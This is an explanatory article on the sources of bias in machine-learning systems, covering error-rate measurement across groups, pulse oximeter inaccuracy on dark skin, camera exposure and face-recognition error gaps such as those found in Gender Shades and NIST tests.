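# Where bias in machine-learning systems comes from, and how to find the groups it disadvantages

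## What does it mean to say that a machine-learning system is biased?

A machine-learning system is software that works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and employers to sort job applications. A system is biased when its errors or decisions differ systematically between groups of people in a way that puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, a speech recogniser may make more mistakes with one accent than another, or a lending model may turn down more applicants from one part of a city. The disadvantaged group may be a familiar one, such as women or older people, or it may be people with a combination of traits that nobody thought to check before the system went into use.

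"Bias" has other meanings too, and mixing them causes a good deal of confusion in the field. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how people build machine-learning systems.

### From a problem to a working model

Most of the systems in question are supervised models, which learn from examples that come with the right answer attached. Suppose a company wants software to shortlist job applicants, a toy case that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) work through in their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. The builders go through roughly these steps:

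| Step | In the hiring case | Training data or design choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem and target variable | Predict an employee's average review score after two years | Design choice |
| Collected examples | Records of past employees | Training data |
| Labels | The review scores that managers gave those employees | Training data, but on the border |
| Features | College grades and interview score | Design choice |
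| Architecture | A weighted sum of the two features | Design choice |
| Loss function | The squared gap between predicted and actual score | Design choice |
| Training | Software finds the weights with the lowest average loss | Both together |
| Threshold | Shortlist everyone above a cut-off | Design choice |
| Deployment | Recruiters apply the model to new applicants | Partly outside both |

The company wants good employees, but its files contain no direct measure of how good an employee is. The builders therefore pick a target variable, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Here they picked managers' review scores. If they had picked sales closed instead, the model would favour different people. Because the model learns to predict the review scores, any prejudice in the managers' reviews carries over into its predictions.

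Leaving gender out of a model's features, or inputs, does not remove information about gender, because other features may act as proxies for it. The textbook's example is the age at which someone started programming, which differs on average between men and women but also gives real information about their experience.

The architecture is the general form of the model: a weighted sum in this case, a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable weights in others. The loss function sets the penalty for each wrong prediction. Training then adjusts the weights of the model $f$ to make the average penalty over the $n$ examples as small as possible:

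$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the features of example $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $J$ for the loss. Each example has the same weight in this sum, so a group that makes up a tenth of the examples contributes a tenth of the terms.

Builders normally hold some examples back from training and use them to test the finished model. Even a good test result may not carry over to real use, because the people the model is used on after release may differ from the people in the data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call these two groups the use population and the development population. They also point out that a judge who receives a risk score may read it in ways its makers never expected, a problem that arises in deployment rather than in the data or the model.

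Labelling involves both data and design, as an example from Suresh and Guttag shows. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, and it scores women lower. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve. The detector had lacked examples, while the hiring model used flawed ratings in place of actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source repeated the flaw. The ratings were data, but treating them as a true measure of qualification was a design decision. Suresh and Guttag find the phrase "biased data" too broad to be useful because it could describe both engineers' problems.

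Filtering is another border case between data and design. A rule that discards web pages containing certain words is a few lines of code, but all it does is change the training examples. Systems that generate text or images have more of these mixed steps. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) adds pre-training to the classical pipeline, followed by fine-tuning on smaller task-specific datasets, prompt writing, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last step, people's judgements of outputs train a second model, which is used to steer the first. The judgements are labelled examples, but the developer wrote the instructions that the judges follow. Some of the disagreement over whether bias comes mainly from data or from design is about how to classify such steps.

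### Statistical bias and unfair disadvantage

Statisticians used "bias" as a technical term long before people worried about unfair hiring software. An estimate $\hat\theta$ of a true value $\theta$ is statistically biased when it is wrong on average, that is, when $E[\hat\theta]-\theta$ is not zero. If a sample of people averages 210 cm in height and the population averages 170 cm, the discrepancy is 40 cm. Statistical bias does not necessarily harm any group of people.

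Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use Amazon to illustrate the two senses of bias. If the company's predicted delivery times were always a few hours too early, that would be statistical bias. A 2016 investigation illustrates the other sense. It found that in many American cities, white people were more than twice as likely as Black people to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency and that race was not a factor. That may well be true, and its cost estimates may have been accurate, but the disparity still existed. The three researchers remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit.

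Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set out the moral sense of "bias" in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which later work still starts from. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a shorter account of the same scheme, defines a technology as biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. On this account, discrimination is unfair when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A systematic error that leads to no unfair outcome is therefore not bias, and neither is a single unfair outcome that follows no pattern.

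An example from the philosopher Catherine Stinson illustrates the definition without machine learning. School boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils into online classes by surname for the 2020–21 year, then fell behind in hiring teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet had no teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calculates from American census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so the initial works as a proxy for race. An exam hall that seats students by surname sorts them just as sharply, but it disadvantages nobody because every student gets a desk and enough light.

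Not everyone uses "bias" in the moral sense. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, keep the older meaning of systematic error and list more than forty ways such errors can enter a project. They consider a real, correctly measured difference between populations a characteristic of those populations rather than a bias, however unfair it may be. Suresh and Guttag would call some of the same cases "historical bias", which can arise even from perfect measurement. For example, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search that returned 5% women for "CEO" would reflect that fact exactly, but its accuracy would not settle whether it should. The two definitions mostly lead to the same checks on data and models, but they differ on what to do when those checks find no error and one group still fares worse.

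### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases into three kinds by their origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. Designers can introduce it without noticing, as when they write educational software that suits boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from how designers resolve technical problems, including the limits of hardware and the difficulty of turning a vague human concept into a number. Emergent bias appears only in use, often some time after the design is finished, because knowledge, users or values have changed. For instance, American teaching software that rewards competitive play may disadvantage pupils from a more cooperative culture.

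The scheme works less well for newer systems. The city of Boston used a smartphone app, Street Bump, to gather reports of potholes from the phones' sensors. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. Stinson asks which of the three kinds of bias this is. One can make a case for each, because the inequality in phone ownership existed beforehand, the app relied on hardware that only some phones contain, and the users differed from the ones the designers had in mind.

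She proposes asking separately where in the system the bias is located and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. She locates bias along a sequence of stages, from problem selection through data collection, algorithm design and model building to the system's use. She places responsibility on a scale from deliberate discrimination through recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (missing a risk one should have seen) to accident.

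Where a bias enters a system and who is responsible for it are separate questions. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a classifier to predict "criminality" from identity photographs. Stinson locates the bias in the choice of problem, and calls it negligence because the history of such attempts was easy to look up. The shortage of Black and female faces in the collections behind face-analysis software is a bias in the data, but she traces it to who gets to work in computer science and where, and is reluctant to blame individual researchers. The Toronto boards are a less clear case. Engineers who want to repair a system need to know where the bias enters, while a court or a person seeking redress will usually care more about who is responsible. A programmer's good intentions are not evidence that the model is sound.

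### Counting errors group by group

Many systems answer a yes-or-no question, and they can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a yes where the truth is no; a false negative is a no where the truth is yes. With FP and FN for the numbers of these errors, and TP and TN for the correct yeses and noes, the two rates are

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{false negative rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

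The denominators of error rates are easy to get wrong. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of rearrest, became the best-known case after the newsroom ProPublica examined it in 2016 and counted scores of five to ten as "high risk". With that cutoff, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains, the false positive rate is the share of defendants flagged as high risk among those who were *not* rearrested. The share of flagged defendants who were not rearrested is a different number, and one can rise while the other falls.

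The two rates can also differ widely within a single group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a diagnostic model that had a sensitivity of 0.10 and a specificity of 0.95 in a group made up largely of men with a high body-mass index. It missed 90% of the people in the group who had the condition and wrongly flagged 5% of those who didn't. If 50 in every 1,000 people in the group had the condition, the model would find 5 of them and miss 45. It would still classify about 91% of the group correctly, because most of the group would be healthy and it classifies most healthy people correctly.

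A model can have the same error rates in two groups and still produce different outcomes for them. In the hiring example, suppose that, by the company's own ratings, 50% of the applicants in one group would do the job well and 30% in a second group. These shares are the groups' base rates. If the model has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 10% in both groups, it shortlists 50% of the first group and 34% of the second. Whether this difference is unfair depends largely on where the 30% comes from. If managers underrate people in the second group, the equal error rates are misleading, because they only measure agreement with the managers.

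*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that when base rates differ between two groups and prediction is imperfect, no score can meet three conditions at once. A given score must mean the same probability of having the predicted trait in both groups, people who have the trait must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows that in the COMPAS data, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a "high risk" label that is equally reliable for both groups cannot have the same error rates for both.

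A system's overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, if a system errs on 2% of the 900 people in group A and 20% of the 100 people in group B, it makes 18 errors in A and 20 in B, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. Members of B face ten times the error rate of members of A, and they account for more than half of the errors despite being a tenth of the people. If a new version halves the error rate in A to 1% but raises it in B to 25%, the total falls to 34 errors, so the overall rate improves even though B is worse off. The overall rate also depends on the mix of people in the test. With 500 people from each group, the original system would have an error rate of 11%.

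The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's errors separately for each group. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration's requirement that clinical trial results be reported by race, gender and age. They say the idea is simple but a good test is hard to design. For example, testing a face-identification system only on pictures in which software has already detected a face leaves out everyone whose face the detector missed. They add that, besides performing worse for some groups, a system may demean or stereotype people, a harm that error rates do not measure.

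Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. With 100 people in group B, an observed error rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 28%, which is still clearly worse than A. With 10 people and two errors, the range is about 3% to 56%, too wide to be of much use. Combining attributes quickly makes groups small. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in the example. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) accordingly treats full coverage of such combinations as infeasible.

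A performance gap between groups does not show what caused it. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. If an illness is harder to recognise in old age, for example, even a model with no flaws will make more errors on an older group. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the test data so that the groups match on such a factor, then comparing again. The problem is harder when the test set is itself a skewed sample, such as only those patients who managed to see a doctor. Error rates may be equal in that sample even when there is a real gap among everyone else, and the test data cannot reveal that gap without some assumption about how people came to be in the sample. Group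 rates also do not show whether an attribute itself affected a particular decision. Testers examine this by changing the attribute in a single input and comparing the outputs.

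## Why do some light-based sensors work less well on dark skin?

An optical sensor measures light that has bounced off the body or passed through it. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs some of that light. It absorbs blue light most, green and red less, and near-infrared much less still. Dark skin therefore returns a weaker signal than light skin, and how much weaker depends on the colour of light the sensor uses. A weaker signal may still be good enough, but it causes errors when the designers set a cut-off too high for it, or when the device turns the signal into a number with a formula that fits light skin better than dark.

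Many of these devices contain no learned model, but manufacturers calibrate some of them on volunteers, and a mostly light-skinned group of volunteers has the same effect as unrepresentative training data. Sensor errors also enter learned models that use the readings as input, such as hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate.

### Soap dispensers

An automatic soap dispenser typically has a small infrared lamp next to a light detector. A hand under the spout reflects some of the infrared light onto the detector. The pump runs only when the reflected light exceeds a fixed level, so no soap comes out if the hand reflects too little.

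In August 2017 Chukwuemeka Afigbo, who then worked at Facebook, posted a video of a dispenser that gave soap to a light-skinned hand but not to a dark-skinned one. It also dispensed soap onto a white paper towel. A 2015 video from a hotel in Atlanta had shown much the same thing. Both videos spread widely as examples of racist technology.

The videos show particular dispensers failing on particular hands. It is reasonable to infer that melanin was the cause, since white paper reflects a lot of infrared light, but the hands may also have differed in distance or angle. Melanin absorbs little near-infrared light, so a dispenser with a generous margin should work for everybody. Finding out how common the fault is would mean testing many dispensers with many hands at fixed distances. A brighter lamp or a lower cut-off would fix the fault without any data about people.

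### How a pulse oximeter works

The pulse oximeter is a more serious case, and a far more closely studied one. Nurses clip it to a patient's finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* explains that the device shines red light at 660 nanometres and infrared light at 940. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared, so it estimates saturation by comparing the absorption of the two.

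The finger also contains skin, bone and blood in the veins, all of which absorb light. To isolate the arteries, the device uses the fact that each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger. It splits the signal at each wavelength into a pulsing part (AC) and a steady part (DC) and calculates

$$R=\frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

In theory, this ratio removes the effect of skin colour. If pigment blocks 40% of the red light, the pulsing and steady parts both fall to 60% of their former size, and $R$ stays the same.

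That argument treats skin as a uniform filter in front of the blood. In real tissue, light scatters and reaches the detector by many paths, and pigment can change how much light arrives by each one. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakens the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. As a result, the device's output also responds less to those changes.

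The device still has to convert $R$ into a percentage. Manufacturers do this with a calibration curve. They lower the oxygen in healthy volunteers' blood under controlled conditions, measure the true saturation in samples from an artery, and fit a curve that links the two. A common textbook approximation is

$$\text{reading} = 110 - 25R$$

Suppose, for illustration, that pigment lowers $R$ by 5%. At a true saturation of 90%, $R$ is 0.76 instead of 0.80, and the device reads 91%. At a true saturation of 80%, $R$ is 1.14 instead of 1.20, and the device reads 81.5%. The overestimate grows from 1 to 1.5 percentage points as the patient gets worse.

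The calibration curve is in effect a very small model with one input, and the volunteers' measurements are its training data. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026), in *Research Highlights How Racial Bias in Pulse Oximeters Affects Black Patients*, reports that manufacturers have often calibrated on mostly light-skinned people. More varied volunteers would help, but if the same $R$ corresponds to different saturations in light and dark skin, no single curve can be right for both. The device would then have to be redesigned to take another measurement that distinguishes the two cases.

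### What hospital records showed

Reports that oximeters perform worse on dark skin go back nearly 40 years, according to a critique by the anaesthetist Michael Lipnick and colleagues, summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2005 Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. The subject got wide attention only in 2020, during the covid-19 pandemic, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published an analysis of hospital records.

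*Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* describes a retrospective study of about 10,000 patients. The researchers compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples to look for occult hypoxaemia, dangerously low oxygen that the oximeter fails to reveal. Among patients with a reading of 92 to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients in one cohort, and in 17.0% and 6.2% in a second. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a hospital may discharge a Black patient who reads 92% but needs oxygen.

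These percentages are shares of everyone with a fairly reassuring reading, not false negative rates. So if the Black patients in the records were sicker on average, more of them would have had hidden low oxygen even with a device that worked equally well on everyone.

The study also pooled readings from devices by many manufacturers, as *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* points out, so it can't show which models are at fault. And it used patients' recorded race, a rough proxy for skin colour. The Masimo paper cites a study of covid-19 patients in which, at true saturations of 85 to 89%, oximeters overestimated saturation by 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in white patients. Pigment alone doesn't obviously explain why the error was larger in Asian patients than in Black patients.

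Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a study of 26,603 patients in which occult hypoxaemia occurred in 3.6% of white and 6.2% of Black patients, a smaller gap than in Sjoding's study. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that the condition is likely more common in Black patients. It finds suggestive but not firm evidence that this leads to worse treatment.

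### Measuring skin tone

Researchers have to measure skin pigment to find out whether it is the cause. Hospitals do not routinely measure it, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, which is why so many studies use race instead. Researchers who do measure pigment mainly use one of three scales.

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types, from skin that always burns in the sun to skin that never does. Dermatologists devised it in the 1970s to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment, so it describes how skin reacts to sunlight more than how dark it is. People also misjudge their own type, and the scale doesn't distinguish well between darker skin tones.

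The Monk scale has ten colour swatches, which an observer compares with a person's skin. It covers dark skin in more detail, and observers tend to agree with one another. But they still judge by eye, so the lighting and the quality of the printed swatches affect the result.

The individual typology angle comes from an instrument, usually a spectrophotometer held against the skin. The instrument records lightness ($L^*$, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and yellowness ($b^*$), and the angle is

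$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Skin with $L^*=65$ and $b^*=15$ has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With $L^*=35$ and the same $b^*$, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark. The angle leaves out redness, so blood flow affects it less, but it varies between parts of the body. It also becomes unstable when $b^*$ is small. At a constant $L^*$ of 30, lowering $b^*$ from 10 to 6 changes the angle from −63° to −73°.

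In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), the largest study to use the angle on patients, Martin, Doidge and colleagues tested five cheap models of fingertip oximeter that Britain's National Health Service had given covid-19 patients to use at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with dark skin, and collected 11,018 oximeter readings paired with arterial blood samples. All five models read higher on darker skin. At the same true saturation, the average reading was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, depending on the model, for a typical dark-skinned patient (−44°) than for a typical light-skinned one (46°).

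That had a large effect on missed cases, though it sounds trivial. NHS guidance told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Martin and colleagues measured how often the reading was above 94% when the true saturation was 92% or less. Across the five models, this false negative rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Within each model, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high as for light skin.

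Darker-skinned patients had fewer false alarms, so the devices were not simply less accurate for them. At high saturations all five models read too low, and on dark skin the upward shift partly cancelled that error. A different cut-off would catch some of the missed cases but cause more false alarms. It would not remove the whole problem, because the devices also tended to be worse at distinguishing low oxygen from normal on darker skin.

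Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the skin-tone effect worse, so the rates may be lower among people at home. The results also aren't direct evidence about the more expensive oximeters on hospital wards. But they agree with a laboratory test on healthy volunteers, cited by Martin and colleagues, that also measured skin tone with an instrument. Nine of the 11 fingertip oximeters in that test performed worse on the darkest skin. Two earlier clinical studies of about 400 patients each had reached different conclusions about whether skin tone mattered, and in both it was judged by eye. Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, have since measured skin tone with an instrument in a comparison of three oximeters in intensive care.

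### Sleep apnoea and follow-up care

Doctors also use oximeters to diagnose sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Under a common rule, a breathing disturbance counts towards the severity score only if oxygen saturation drops by at least 4%. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports a test of this rule by researchers at Mass General Brigham in two American cohorts. Among disturbances visible in the airflow record, the share that met the rule was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Scoring by the heart's response to each disturbance showed no comparable gap.

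The weakened response in the pig experiment would explain this result, but a constant overestimate would not. If a device always read two points too high, a drop of four points would still show as four. With the 5% reduction in $R$ from the earlier example, a true drop of 4 points shows as 3.8 and does not count. But the Boston researchers compared people by race, not by measured skin tone, and other physical differences between the groups could affect how far oxygen falls. They have stronger evidence that the score misses something important, because the heart-rate measure was associated with later cardiovascular events or death in Black participants and the oxygen-based measures were not.

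Marcella Alsan and colleagues examined 3.5 million emergency department visits at hospitals for American military veterans between 2014 and 2018. Black patients received significantly less follow-up care than white patients with the same oximeter reading, The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education reports. One would expect them to need more, since the same reading tends to mean lower true oxygen in a Black patient. The oximeter can't be the whole explanation, though. Doctors who relied on the reading alone would have treated both groups equally, and Black patients would have been undertreated only because the reading hid their greater need.

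### New rules and new devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but few reported doing so. In an analysis described by Sleep Review, only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The international standard for oximeters required readings from just ten people and set no conditions on skin tone, according to Martin and colleagues.

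In January 2025 the FDA proposed much stricter tests in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. The draft recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired readings, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of the Monk scale. At least half of those in the darkest band should also have a typology angle of −50° or lower. None of the volunteers should have taken part in the calibration study, just as test examples in machine learning should be held back from training.

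The draft sets limits for two kinds of error. Overall accuracy must be better than 3%, measured by the root mean square error, which engineers write as $A_{RMS}$. With $b$ for the average error (the statistical bias) and $s$ for the scatter around it,

$$A_{RMS}=\sqrt{b^2+s^2}$$

The gap in average error between skin-tone groups must also be below 1.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

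Martin and colleagues argue that a limit of 1.5 points is too lenient, and a made-up device shows why. Suppose its readings are on average 0.7 points too low on light skin and 0.7 too high on dark skin, with a scatter of 2 points in both groups. Its $A_{RMS}$ is then 2.1 in each group, and the gap of 1.4 points is within the limit. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, then among patients with a true saturation of 92%, the device reads above 94% for about 9% of those with light skin and about 26% of those with dark skin. A device could therefore meet the proposed limits and still miss low oxygen nearly three times as often in dark-skinned patients.

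The draft has moved slowly. The FDA's plan for the 2026 fiscal year, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, listed the pulse oximeter guidance only among documents under construction. On 1 October 2026 the agency made finalising it a second-tier priority for the next fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA will publish documents in that tier if resources permit. Even a final version would be a recommendation without legal force. The international standard has changed faster, with a new edition published in 2026.

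Manufacturers are already changing their designs, although the FDA's recommendations are still in draft. In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance for an oximeter with a new processor, Nell-EQ (*Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*, 3BL Media). The processor uses extra optical information about the individual patient, which a single calibration curve cannot replace. Medtronic reported an $A_{RMS}$ between 1.33% and 1.69% from tests on 71 volunteers, fewer than half the number the FDA draft recommends. Twenty of the volunteers were in the darkest band of the Monk scale.

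The clearance record for a related monitor with the same processor, which Innolitics reproduces under *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)*, supports the main claim. It reports accuracy within 2.0% $A_{RMS}$ in tests across subgroups of both the Monk scale and the typology angle. But Martin and colleagues found that $A_{RMS}$ is insensitive to differences between skin tones, so this result does not show that the device misses low oxygen equally often in every group.

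Philips made a more specific claim in July 2026. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an $A_{RMS}$ of 1.6% and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin, at saturations from 85 to 100%. If "accuracy" here means average error, the gap is less than a third of what the FDA draft would allow. These are the company's own figures from controlled laboratory tests, whereas the highest rates of missed low oxygen were found in sick patients.

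### Heart-rate wearables

Most smartwatches and fitness bands measure heart rate with green light, which melanin absorbs more strongly than the red and infrared light of an oximeter. But their task is easier, because they only have to find the rhythm of the pulse, which can be the same in a weak signal as in a strong one. An oximeter has to compare the sizes of two signals, so a distortion of either one changes the reading.

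The evidence on wearables is mixed. Anna Shcherbina and colleagues tested seven wrist-worn devices on 60 volunteers in 2017 and found larger errors with darker skin. In 2020 Brinnae Bent and colleagues tested six devices on 53 people across the Fitzpatrick skin types. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but errors were about 30% larger during activity than at rest. Each skin-tone group was so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. Movement appears to be the bigger source of error, and skin tone may matter mainly when the signal is already poor.

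### Cameras

A camera usually has no fixed light of its own and adjusts its exposure to the brightness of the scene, so a face in front of a bright window can come out too dark. Dark skin reflects less light, so facial detail disappears sooner, and software cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

This became a public controversy in December 2009, when Desi Cryer and Wanda Zamen, two colleagues at an American shop, posted a video about a Hewlett-Packard computer whose webcam was supposed to turn and zoom to follow the user's face. It followed Zamen, who is white, but not Cryer, who is Black. Hewlett-Packard replied that the software looked for contrast between the eyes and the upper cheeks and nose, and could work less well in poor light. Like the soap dispenser videos, this one shows a failure but not its cause. The company's explanation fits the physics but does not excuse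 the design, since people often use webcams in poorly lit rooms.

Controlled research has since linked image capture to how well face recognition works. In 2019 Cynthia Cook and colleagues had 363 volunteers walk through eleven commercial face-capture systems and measured how much light each person's skin reflected. Darker skin was associated with longer processing times and lower similarity scores between two images of the same person, and reflectance predicted these effects better than self-reported race did. The effect varied between systems and was almost negligible for the most accurate one. All eleven sets of images went through the same recognition software, so the differences between systems probably came from the cameras and lighting.

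In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Haiyu Wu and colleagues examined the opposite error, in which software mistakes two different people for the same person. They found that these false matches became more frequent when both images were underexposed or both were overexposed, because either extreme leaves less information in the image of the face. They recommend adjusting the lighting for each person when taking official photographs, instead of using one setting for everybody.

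## How unequal are the errors of face analysis and face recognition?

Face software can work less well for some groups than for others, even with a well-exposed photograph. The size of the gap depends on which of three tasks the software performs. Classification puts a single face into a category, such as male or female. Verification compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a passport gate does. Search compares one photograph with a large collection, called a gallery, and returns the most similar faces. Engineers write verification as 1:1 and search as 1:N, where N is the number of images in the gallery. News reports often call all three "facial recognition", but the error rate for one task is a poor guide to the error rates for the others.

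### How one threshold produces different error rates

For verification and search, the software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It declares a match when the similarity score reaches a threshold $T$. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. The rates are

$$\text{false match rate}=\frac{\text{different-person pairs scoring at least } T}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

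$$\text{false non-match rate}=\frac{\text{same-person pairs scoring below } T}{\text{all same-person pairs}}$$

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a system normally applies one fixed threshold to everybody because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

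Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of different-person pairs follow a normal distribution in two groups, A and B, with the same spread. If the threshold lies four standard deviations above A's average, about 3 in 100,000 comparisons in A give a false match. If B's average is one standard deviation higher than A's, the threshold is only three standard deviations above B's average, and B's rate is 135 in 100,000, or 43 times as high. If B's average were only half a standard deviation higher, its rate would still be seven times A's.

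A stricter threshold lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them. Raising it by one more standard deviation cuts B's rate to 3 in 100,000, but A's rate falls by a larger factor, so the ratio grows to about 110. A headline that one group suffers 100 times as many false matches as another therefore means little without the rates.

Searches multiply the problem, because each one involves many comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person who is not in the gallery would be

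$$1-(1-\text{false match rate})^N$$

With the original threshold and a gallery of 100 people from the person's own group, that chance is 0.3% for group A and 12.6% for group B. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so testers have to measure their errors directly.

To measure false matches in verification, NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. People in most random pairs would look nothing alike, so the error rate would be low and wouldn't show how well the software tells similar people apart.

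### Gender Shades

The best-known study of bias in face software, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested products that classify faces as male or female. Existing test collections were poorly suited to comparing groups because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by the Fitzpatrick skin scale, with the three lighter types as one group and the three darker types as another.

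They then ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. The table gives the share of faces each product labelled with the wrong sex.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

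Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% hid the fact that its product failed on one in five darker-skinned women. Comparing results by skin colour alone would also have hidden part of the pattern, because Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, and almost all of its errors were on women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. Among darker-skinned women, the error rate had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. It was much higher for two companies that the first study had not covered, at 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. Public criticism probably contributed to the difference. But the second audit used the same portraits as the first, so it doesn't show how far the improvement extended to other photographs.

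Amazon correctly objected that labelling a face by sex is a different task from recognising a person. Software that labels a woman as a man may still match two photographs of her, and the often-quoted 34.7% is a rate of errors in labelling sex, not in identifying people. But the objection was no reason to think that recognition was any fairer, which only a separate test could establish. Classification has continued to improve. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are shrinking in the newest age-estimation software.

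### NIST's tests of recognition

NIST's first large study of group differences, published in December 2019, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False match rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. In verification, false matches were generally most common among people born in East Asia or in West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men. Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used to train an algorithm affect its error rates for different groups.

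In searches of American police photographs, false positives were most frequent for Black women. But search algorithms from some developers had no detectable gap in false positives.

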